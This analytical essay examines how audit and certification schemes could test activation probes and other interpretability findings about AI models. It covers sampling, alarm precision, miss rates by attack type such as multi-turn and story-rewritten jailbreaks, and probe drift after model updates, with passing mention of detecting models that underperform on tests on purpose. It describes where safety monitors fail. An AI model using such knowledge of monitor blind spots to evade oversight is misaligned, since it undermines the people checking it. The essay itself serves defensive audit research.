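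## Whether internal findings can be sampled

An examiner with private test prompts still has to decide how many to use and what the result implies for requests outside the set. Auditors answer both questions by sampling. A probe's production logs are well suited to sampling. Attacks are harder to sample because they are rare in ordinary traffic, and it isn't clear what one would sample for a circuit.

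### How many items an auditor needs

*ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a financial auditing standard from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, defines the population as the entire set of data about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion, and sampling units as the individual items in it. Every unit must have a chance of selection. For a test of a control, the auditor also sets a tolerable rate of deviation, the highest rate of departures from the control that the auditor will accept.

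Suppose the provider's policy requires staff to review every alarm from the probe within 24 hours. The population is all the alarms in the audit period, each alarm is a sampling unit, and a late review is a deviation. Solved for the sample size, the earlier formula for a limit on the failure rate tells the auditor how many random alarms $n$ to check for a tolerable rate $r$ and confidence $c$, if none of the reviews is late:

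$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-r)},$$

rounded up.

| Tolerable rate | Items needed at 95% confidence, if none deviates |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of a large population has a negligible effect, as FRC notes, so a sample of 59 alarms supports the same limit whether the probe raised 10,000 or a million. A single deviation matters much more. If one of the 59 reviews was late, the auditor can say only that the rate of late reviews is below 7.8%, and would need a sample of 93 alarms with no more than one late review to lower that limit to 5%. An older PCAOB rule therefore directed auditors to consider the likely rate of deviations when choosing a sample size, as well as the tolerable rate and the risk they could accept.

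The same arithmetic casts doubt on the provider's own test. The provider's probe missed 20 of 500 attacks, or 4%, and the policy allowed 5%. Even if the 500 were a random sample of all attacks, an auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate was below about 5.8%. The test would have supported the 5% limit only if the probe had missed 16 or fewer.

### Four possible populations

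For an internal finding, the auditor first has to decide what the population is. Each choice supports a different conclusion.

| Population | Sampling unit | What a clean sample supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collection of test prompts | A prompt | The probe rarely errs on prompts from this collection | Prompts that nobody thought to include |
| Conversations with customers | A conversation | The probe rarely erred in this period | Later periods, and attacks that nobody has tried yet |
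| Model versions | A release | The provider tested most of its releases | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Components of one model | A connection or a feature | Few components differ from their description | How the components work together |

Providers usually have too few model versions to sample. A provider with six releases in a year can't supply a sample of 59, so the auditor should check all six. The Cloud Security Alliance's steps for sampling models under AIS-04 are more useful for a company with dozens of models.

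An auditor sampling conversations has to be consistent about whether the unit is a message or a whole conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per item would raise at least one alarm on 40.1% of harmless tasks if each task gave it ten independent chances. By the same calculation, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would raise an alarm in 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. The true figure is probably lower, because messages in one conversation resemble each other. That resemblance also makes 59 messages from three conversations much weaker evidence than 59 messages from 59 conversations.

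Sampling from any of these populations does little to protect against an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that causes the probe to misclassify it. A random sample of 2,995 prompts would include no such prompt 97% of the time, and the auditor would correctly report an error rate below 0.1%. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every request, and the reported rate, which describes only present use, would no longer apply.

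### Testing a probe in production

A probe that runs on live traffic produces scores, alarms and tickets, which an auditor can test over the period covered by a Type 2 report. The auditor first needs evidence that this set of records is complete. If the service handled 1,000,000 requests and the log contains 998,700 scores, either the probe did not run on 1,300 requests or their scores were lost. Software can check every request against the log, so this step does not require sampling.

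The auditor can then draw 59 alarms and check when staff reviewed each one. Under the FRC's standard, an item the auditor cannot test counts as a deviation, so a missing ticket has the same effect as a late review.

Anthropic has published figures of the kind such logs could confirm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier. Anthropic ran it in a "shadow deployment" on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million requests would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags.

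These figures give an upper limit on false alarms, since the system cannot have wrongly flagged more requests than it flagged in total, but they don't measure misses. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system's resistance to attack separately, by inviting people to break it. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

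An auditor could check that count too, but it doesn't mean that an attack has a one-in-198,000 chance of succeeding. The testers chose their attempts and could learn from failed ones, and anyone who knew the successful method could use it again immediately.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is at the lower end of the results for deception probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite. If 100 requests in a million are bad, the probe catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are right.

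This share is the probe's precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate it as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad cases, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. The following table keeps the probe the same and changes only $\pi$.

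| Share of requests that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 8% | 89% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.94% |

Test sets usually have attack rates like those at the top of the table. In the 11 published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. Their own experiments used detectors that read records of an AI agent's tool use, not activations, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

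Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of harmless cases that looked suspicious was changed. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. That figure is a stand-in drawn from malicious user requests, and a certifier who used it for a service with far fewer bad cases would greatly overestimate how often an alarm is correct.

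A probe with low precision can still be useful when combined with a second check. A second check with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real checks share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two such classifiers, which is a reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

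However, the rarity of attacks makes the reviews harder to audit. A random sample of 59 from the 10,094 alarms would contain no real attack about 57% of the time. Staff who closed every alarm as false without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, and an auditor who checked only the dates on the tickets would find no deviations. The auditor could send known attacks through the system, as in the fault tests under the Cloud Security Alliance's CCC-07, and see whether staff recognise them.

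### Where detection rates come from

In principle, an auditor could estimate the detection rate from real traffic. At one attack in 10,000 requests, the auditor would need a random sample of about 590,000 requests to find 59 attacks, and someone would have to label every request correctly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows how accurate the labelling must be. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. At one attack in 10,000, the same labeller would wrongly flag about ten requests for every real attack.

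An auditor could reduce the work by sampling suspicious requests more heavily and using weights to correct for the uneven selection. But if the auditor uses the probe's own scores to decide which requests are suspicious, the attacks the probe misses are the least likely to be sampled. Any that are sampled would carry very large weights, which makes the estimate imprecise.

Developers therefore measure detection on attacks that they or their contractors construct. The tests of the Gemini probes show the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms partly on random user traffic with personal information removed. The attacks came from cybersecurity experts, from language models that generated conversations, and from lists of known tricks. The probe they selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts. Its miss rate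 depended heavily on the type of attack:

- 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks
- 3.0% of attacks inside very long prompts
- 8.6% of short attacks
- 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns
- 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories

A provider could thus truthfully advertise a detection rate of 98% or 58%. To combine the results into one figure, it would need to know how common each type is among real attacks. If 90% were short attacks and 10% were stories, the probe would miss about 12%. With the proportions reversed, it would miss 39%.

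More test prompts would narrow the margin of error for each type but would not determine the proportions. If experts draw a random sample from the attacks they have collected, the formula gives a valid limit for that collection. The auditor cannot project the result to attacks outside the collection, because they had no chance of being selected.

A probe's detection rate also depends on its threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because they wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary requests. In an earlier version, which used a factor of 50, the same probe design wrongly flagged only 0.2% of short harmless prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks. An auditor who compares two providers' detection rates therefore also needs their false-alarm rates.

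### Rerunning a one-off test

An examiner can rerun a one-off test on prompts the provider has not seen, even though the test leaves no stream of events to sample. In the pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose, the provider has to word its claim so that the examiner can decide whether it is true using a held-out set that the examiner controls. For example, the provider could claim that the model refuses detailed requests for help with making bioweapons. If the examiner drew 299 such requests at random from a bank of 10,000 and the model refused them all, the examiner could say with 95% confidence that the model complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in the bank.

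The claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to fit into this form. An auditor must clearly define a deviation before drawing a sample, and a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" that activates on three prompts may or may not count as one.

The pilot also requires the provider's probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't determine how many attacks an alarm set at a particular threshold would catch. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor that combined activations with the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught 64% of the bad cases. In another test, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 bad cases. The experiment's rules required 40 such cases for a firm conclusion.

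Setting the threshold requires a separate sample. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses the formula above to calculate that a 5% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence requires 59 independent harmless cases, and a 10% limit requires 29. One of its experiments had only 23 harmless cases, so the paper set no threshold for it instead of reporting the result of zero false alarms. Measuring the detection rate requires another sample, made up of bad cases. The harmless cases must also resemble those in later use. In the experiment with the 38 bad cases, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

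### Explanations without an obvious unit

A circuit is a claim that many parts work together in a particular way, which makes it difficult to divide into items. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and a circuit for the Mary-and-John task contains 200 of them. To check that nothing else matters, an auditor could pick 59 of the remaining connections at random and remove them one at a time. If the behaviour never changed, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the remaining connections affect it. But 5% is about 1,600 connections, eight times as many as the circuit contains. Testing 299 connections and finding no change would only lower that limit to about 320.

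An auditor could test every connection in a model this small one at a time, but even that would not establish which ones matter. If either of two connections is enough to produce the right answer, the auditor has to remove both to see that they matter, and 32,291 connections form more than 500 million pairs.

The circuit's own parts are easier to check. Lan and colleagues describe a minimality condition, which requires every component to be necessary for the circuit to match the model. The auditor can test all 200 connections. Passing this test shows that the circuit contains nothing superfluous, but it may still leave out something important.

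An auditor can also treat the prompts as the population. They could list all the names, places and objects that may appear in a Mary-and-John sentence, draw 299 combinations at random, and check whether the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Random sampling guards against what Lan and colleagues call cherry-picking, where researchers show results only for favourable tasks or examples. A pass would support the claim that the circuit reproduces the model's answers on such sentences, but not that the model uses this circuit, because several different circuits could pass.

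Feature labels from a sparse autoencoder are better suited to sampling. If an autoencoder has 100,000 labelled features, an auditor could draw 59 and ask specialists whether each label fits the inputs that activate its feature. If all 59 fit, probably fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. This would help to assess the labelling process, but a certificate is more likely to depend on one particular feature, such as "avoiding suspicion". The auditor would then need one sample of inputs that activate the feature, to check whether the model is avoiding suspicion, and another of cases where the model is known to be avoiding suspicion, to check whether the feature activates. The second sample again has to be constructed.

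### When the model changes during the audit period

If the provider replaces the model and keeps the probe, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

How well a probe works after a model update depends heavily on the kind of update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and tested them again after 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of the tests after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusal least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that standard probes on one small model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after fine-tuning for refusal, while quantization alone caused no comparable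 drop.

A probe's false-alarm rate can change sharply while its AUROC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across their 18 main comparisons, the AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, yet the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Most of these large changes occurred when an instruction-following model replaced the raw model it came from, a switch that a provider would rarely make in the middle of an audit period. Three of the nine comparisons closer to ordinary updates showed a change of this size.

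The case where false alarms fell is the most worrying for an auditor. Between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%, while its false-alarm rate dropped from about 1% to about 0.055%. In a service with 100 attacks per million requests, correct alarms would fall from 74 to 37 and false ones from 9,999 to about 550. Staff would have far fewer alarms to review and would probably review them faster, and a larger share would be correct. An auditor who sampled only the alarms would think the control had improved, although it now missed more than twice as many attacks.

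The provider can correct the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. Shire and Kim report this correction for nine comparisons in their first group of updates, and it worked in all nine. To find the new detection rate, the provider must also run labelled attacks through the new model. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning by default, and found that an adjustment that takes little work and no new labels repaired every stale probe in a targeted set of tests.

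The auditor has to adjust the sample too. The FRC's standard allows auditors to divide a population into groups, but the results for one group apply only to that group. Suppose the provider changes models after eight months of a 12-month period and alarms arrive at a steady rate. A random sample of 59 would include about 39 alarms from the old model and 20 from the new one. If staff reviewed all 59 on time, the auditor could conclude from the 20 only that no more than about 14% of reviews since the change were late. To lower that limit to 5% for each model, the auditor needs 59 alarms from each.

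## What certification schemes would have to change

All three schemes can already accept an interpretability finding as a process record. To accept one as support for a claim about a property of the model, they would need new rules for each step of the audit, starting with how the provider words the claim. None of them requires an auditor to draw separate samples when the model changes, and none has a pass mark for the results.

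Seth and Sankarapu have drafted rules for several of these steps. Their six-part pilot is a voluntary agreement between a developer and an outside examiner, and they intend it to be detailed enough for two laboratories to run independently.

| Part | What it involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form | The provider claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, and a test can settle whether it does | Yes |
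| Three evidence lines | A probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, alongside ordinary refusal rates | Probes and small-scale patching, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Fixed thresholds | The examiner or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance, and the two sides may agree only on stricter ones | Yes, but the proposed scores lack support |
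| Reproduction in a secure enclave | The examiner reruns the provider's code while the weights stay sealed | Up to about 70 billion parameters, but not at 405 billion or more |
| Compute limit | The two sides fix a budget beforehand, such as one day on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip | Yes, though it may be too small for repeated analyses |
| Publication | The examiner reports whether the results reproduced fully, partly or not at all | Yes, if the contract guarantees it |

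### A claim that a test can settle

To qualify, a provider's claim must be more specific than "the probe reliably detects attacks." For example, the provider could claim that, in version 4.2 of its model and at a threshold of 0.80, the probe misses no more than 5% of the attacks in the examiner's collection and flags no more than 1% of the harmless requests. The examiner can check this by counting how many attacks and harmless requests the probe flags.

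Seth and Sankarapu's claim form excludes the claims for which people most want internal evidence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. An examiner could test their example, a refusal to help with bioweapons, without looking inside the model. A scheme that adopted their form would therefore start with the claims that least need internal evidence.

Internal evidence could still help explain a refusal. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes a similar problem from work as an evaluator of security products. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the evaluator's recording shows the connection closing but not the reason. A model might refuse a question because it asks for a weapon, or only because it names a pathogen. In the second case, an attacker could get an answer by leaving out the name. A probe and a patching result might show which reason caused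 the refusal, although a good set of harmless questions about pathogens might too.

### Criteria and pass marks

Someone other than the provider has to publish the criteria. For a probe that detects attacks, the criteria would define the types of attack and the harmless traffic to test it on, and the highest acceptable error rates. They would need a separate limit on the miss rate for each type of attack, because miss rates can vary widely between types.

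Part 4 of ISO/IEC 15408, the standard known as Common Criteria, gives security evaluators a template for defining evaluation methods. The template is meant to make those methods objective, repeatable and reproducible, so that results from different laboratories are comparable (ISO/IEC, 2023). Each method specifies what the developer must supply and which types of tools the evaluators need. Nobody appears to have written such a method for an interpretability probe.

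The pilot keeps the minimum scores out of the contract so that a provider cannot negotiate them down. The rule is sensible, but the minimum scores are poorly supported. A probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, which means that if every attack is paired with every harmless prompt, the probe must score the attack higher in at least 95% of the pairs. With four attacks and five harmless prompts, that is 19 of the 20 pairs.

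Two probes with an AUROC of 0.95 can perform very differently in use. One might score 95% of attacks above every harmless prompt and the other 5% below all of them. It can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms. Another might score 5% of harmless prompts above every attack and the rest below every attack. If the provider accepts false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, so this probe catches no attacks. A scheme should therefore set limits on misses and false alarms at the threshold in use, and treat AUROC as extra information.

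Seth and Sankarapu base the 0.95 on the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who did not consider the probe a robust defence. The probe's results suggest what a probe can achieve in detecting deception, but not what score would make a bioweapons or cyberattack probe safe to rely on.

The threshold for patching is unclear. Removing the components that the provider identifies must have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the "refusal-rate distribution", which the pilot does not define. If the model refuses 98% of requests and the distribution is over single requests, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02} = 0.14$, so refusals would have to fall by 21 percentage points. If the distribution is over averages of 100 requests, the standard deviation is 0.014, and a fall of 2.1 points would be enough.

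Any positive change passes the comparison before and after safety training, even a rise in AUROC from 0.950 to 0.951. A good model could also fail, because it may have learned to recognise bioweapons requests during ordinary training, and safety training may only have taught it to refuse them.

A standards body could set better limits on miss rates by starting with the harm a missed attack can do. If a service receives 100 attacks a day, a 5% miss rate lets through about five. That may be tolerable if other safeguards stop most of them, but not if one success could cause a disaster.

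### Declared choices and a required level of agreement

Before they see any results, the provider and the examiner should write down the choices behind the finding, such as the layer, the training prompts and the number of probes. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists often do. Auditors can then compare the final report with this list, even if they can't judge every item on it.

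In the pilot, the examiner reruns the provider's published code and logs any deviations, which checks only repeatability. To check reproducibility, the examiner would also have to try other defensible settings and apply something like Mahale's filability rule, which requires a minimum share of the analyses to reach the same conclusion.

Using human analysts to measure what share of competent analysts would agree is expensive. Suppose a scheme wants that share to be at least 80%. If ten analysts chosen at random all reach the same conclusion, the examiner can say with 95% confidence only that the share is above 74%. Showing 80% at the same confidence takes 14 analysts who all agree, and showing 90% takes 29.

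Software can run many more combinations of settings, as long as someone other than the provider writes the list. Running them may take more than one day on an H100. Seth and Sankarapu want a fixed budget partly to stop an examiner from searching until something fails. But too small a budget would also stop an examiner from discovering that the result depends on the provider's settings.

Circuits are not yet suitable for such a rule because they failed it at every tolerance Mahale tried. A frozen probe with a measured error rate is a much better candidate for the first criterion.

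### Access to weights and activations

To rerun a probe, an examiner has to read activations. To repeat a patching experiment, the examiner also has to change them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it and time to study it:

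- AL1: black-box access, minimal information and at least 20 business days
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, in at least the same time
- AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days

Charnock and colleagues classify an evaluator who can only observe activations as having grey-box access, but their AL2 package doesn't include activations. It consists of fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, sampling settings and the responses of safety classifiers. An examiner who wanted to rerun a probe would therefore need either AL3 or a special arrangement. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also been given less than a week for their work.

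The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL3 as going beyond the state of the art. If they are right, a certifier can't rely on the code to obtain activations. The certification scheme would have to require that access before certifying any claim about the model itself. A provider that refused could still have its process records certified.

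A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, could make that condition easier to accept. It is a sealed area of a computer where software can run without the machine's owner seeing the data, and the hardware can sign a record of which program ran. The provider loads the weights, the examiner loads secret test prompts, and the enclave releases only the agreed results. Without an enclave, the examiner could work on the provider's premises or send code to the provider's servers, but would have to trust that the activations came from the right model.

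Enclaves are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used only small, non-production systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, all parties still have to be online at the same time. Seth and Sankarapu consider the overhead prohibitive for models with 405 billion parameters or more. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires the base model, which providers may not want to share.

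### The precedent of Common Criteria

Security evaluators have long looked inside the products they certify. Under Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory evaluates a product such as a firewall or an operating system, and a national scheme reviews the laboratory's work. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration.

The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, evaluators test the product against its specification and read the user guidance, which they can do without the developer's help. At level 2, the developer supplies a basic design and its own test results, and the evaluators repeat some of the tests. Level 3 adds fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment. From level 4, the developer must supply the implementation of all the security functions, typically source code, and the evaluators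 study part of it. Level 5 requires more rigorous design descriptions, and level 6 adds a formal model of selected security policies. At level 7, the evaluators repeat all of the developer's tests.

An AI scheme could also combine outside tests with increasingly deep inspection. The lowest level might cover only behaviour, the next might require the examiner to reproduce some of the provider's internal findings, and a higher one might require the examiner's own analysis of the weights. Buyers could then see how deeply the examiner had inspected the system. The United States has abandoned such levels in its existing security certification and holds every product in a category to the same requirements. Patel explains that this makes products easier to compare but no longer offers different depths of inspection.

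At level 4, trained models stop being comparable to conventional software. An evaluator can trace a requirement such as "lock the account after five wrong passwords" to code that a programmer wrote for that purpose. A model's weights are just as complete a record of the product, but no one wrote them to meet a requirement. Level 6 also requires a modular, layered and simple design. A language model has layers, but training doesn't give each of them a separate, documented function.

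Common Criteria also relies on lists. If a vendor claims that its product supports twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries all twelve. Patel points out that a classifier's behaviour is a learned function with no such list, and considers it an open question what a requirement for a classifier should specify.

Publishing the tests creates another difficulty, because a model trained on published attack prompts may learn to handle only those prompts. Patel advises vendors to run the published tests before the laboratory does. This is good preparation for a firewall, since changing the product to pass a failed test usually fixes the underlying fault. An AI scheme should instead keep the prompts secret and publish how examiners build their tests. Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding marked data to test sets, which would help show later whether a developer had trained on them.

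Evaluators must also check where the provider draws the product's boundary. A simple probe is small enough to inspect completely, so a provider could submit it alone and treat the model as part of its surroundings. The certificate would cover a formula applied to activations, but not whether the activations separate attacks from harmless requests. Patel describes the same failure in certificates that leave out the parts of a product that customers rely on.

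### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar set of ascending levels for audits of whole companies. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the readiness dates are from January 2026.

| Level | Access to the model | Role of interpretability | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, with some internal information | None | $300,000–600,000 per audit | Achievable |
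| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Helps to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests | About $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | White-box, for all models | Comprehensive research on the models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Full access to models and hardware, with continuous verification | Builds on AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

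The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out significant deception, even by a company determined to cheat, with enough confidence for an international treaty.

AAL-3 is the first level to include comprehensive interpretability research, and it also gives auditors authority to examine any system or decision in the company. To check the provider's claim about its probe, auditors need access only to one model version, the probe and the activations it reads, so a certification scheme could accept the claim without waiting for AAL-3. As in AAL-2, the scheme could also have auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and develop statistical signatures to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined.

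The certificate would have to name the service it covers, because the company's internal models may run without the probe. Leaving the service unnamed would risk what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

### Auditors who can judge a probe

An examiner with full access can still miss an obvious fault, such as a threshold that the engineers chose after seeing the test results or attack prompts that are all written in the same style.

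Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist endorsements. The endorsements they suggest include alignment and cybersecurity but not interpretability, which would need its own endorsement. Because few organisations have all the necessary skills, a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation.

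A practical examination would be more informative than a course certificate. The accreditation body could give candidates ten reports on probes, some with planted faults, and count how many faults each candidate finds and how many sound reports each rejects. It could also swap in evidence from another case, as Yoo did, and see who notices. If accredited auditors often disagreed about the same report, that would be evidence that the scheme's criteria or training were inadequate.

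### Retesting and report wording

A certificate for a model property should lapse when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that certifiers list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade the certificate automatically after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change.

A cautious rule for probes would suspend the claim after any change to the weights until the examiner has measured both error rates again. The scheme could later relax this rule for quantization, which rarely degrades probes much. The provider's management-system certificate could remain valid during the suspension, because a probe can get worse even when the provider follows its procedures.

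The auditor's report should put its conclusions about process records and model properties under separate headings. An entry under process records might read, "The provider tested version 4.2 before release, as its policy requires." An entry under model properties might read, "An outside examiner tested the probe in version 4.2 on 3 November, and it met the published limits on the examiner's test set." The second entry should also give the examiner's access, the main settings, the level of agreement and the types of attack the test did not cover. If the examiner did no such test, the report should keep the model properties heading and mark it "not examined".

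The pilot's requirement to publish failures is especially important because, without it, a provider could try five examiners and publish only the one favourable report, and buyers would not know about the other four. A registry could prevent this by listing each test when it begins.

### One claim in three schemes

Suppose the examiner draws 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests at random from a private collection. The probe in version 4.2 misses 36 attacks and flags 4 harmless requests. At 95% confidence, these results show that the probe meets both limits for that collection, missing no more than 5% of attacks and wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless requests. The three schemes would use this result differently.

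| Scheme | Amendment | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Guidance on documenting internal findings, and interpretability skills in the ISO/IEC 42006 competence rules | The provider has a sound process for testing its probe and followed it |
| SOC 2 | An added set of criteria with limits on the probe's errors | In the accountant's opinion, the probe met those limits |
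| STAR for AI | A new control that requires an outside rerun, and registry fields for the result | The provider met the control, and the registry shows the tested claim |

ISO could add guidance to the testing control, A.6.2.4, on recording the claim, the settings, the model version and the level of agreement. ISO/IEC 42006 could require enough time for a rerun and an audit team member who can check these records. But companies may modify the guidance, and the certificate would still cover only the management system. ISO/IEC would need a separate product scheme to certify the probe's error rates.

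Under SOC 2, a signed opinion could cover the claim itself soonest, because accountants can already report on additional criteria. Keeping the prompts secret would help make the criteria objective, and setting separate limits for long prompts and adaptive attackers would help make them complete. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would need a result for every model version in use during the period, not just version 4.2.

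The Cloud Security Alliance could add a control to the model security domain of its matrix. The control would require any provider that cites an internal finding as evidence of safety to let an outside examiner rerun the analysis. The registry entry could show the claim, the checksum of the tested model, the examiner's name and access level, the error rates, the date and whether the result is still current. Providers that self-assess at Level 1 should leave these fields empty.

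### Cost, secrecy, auditor supply and false confidence

Outside examination would be expensive. At the AAL-1 prices above, a provider with six releases a year would pay between $1.8 million and $3.6 million if every release needed a full audit. Most releases would not need one, because once an examiner has built the test, repeating it on a new version mostly takes computing time. One result can also serve all of the provider's customers. According to Patel, Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take years. Vendors pay for them because some government buyers require the certificate. A small company that fine-tunes an open model may not be able to afford the examination, but it could still seek certification of its process records.

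Providers also worry about secrecy. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help someone reverse-engineer a model or even recover its weights, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge between them. They think safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what the task requires, can manage these risks. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the methods that locate the components behind a refusal could also help an attacker disable those components. The examiner can reduce this risk by publishing the error rates and the verdict but not the probe's parameters or the list of components. The full report would go to the company's board and, where appropriate, to regulators.

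The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would examine, and small audit firms may fear lawsuits over a bad result. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, let other experts take part if they disclose theirs, train academic researchers as auditors, and give legal protection to careful work done in good faith. Until these measures take effect, a narrow scheme can make better use of the few available specialists. They could design the probe test and its criteria once, and ordinary testing laboratories could do the routine runs. This would not work for circuit analysis, because each analysis still needs expert judgment.

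The most serious objection is that certification can create false confidence, because better tests would not remove this problem. Researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products with high Common Criteria ratings. In one case Patel cites, they defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Buyers may likewise take a certificate for a probe as proof that the whole model is safe.

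Seth and Sankarapu reply that if their pilot cannot make internal evidence reproducible, governments should ask developers to prove less instead of accepting weaker proof. Certification schemes could apply the same principle and refuse to certify claims that no available test can settle. Clearer reports would also help, though Patel doubts that buyers would read the extra detail. Schemes should therefore control what advertisements say about certification, since buyers are most likely to see that. ISO's rules already restrict what a certified company may print on its packaging, and a scheme for model properties could require every advertisement to name the tested claim, the model version and the date.
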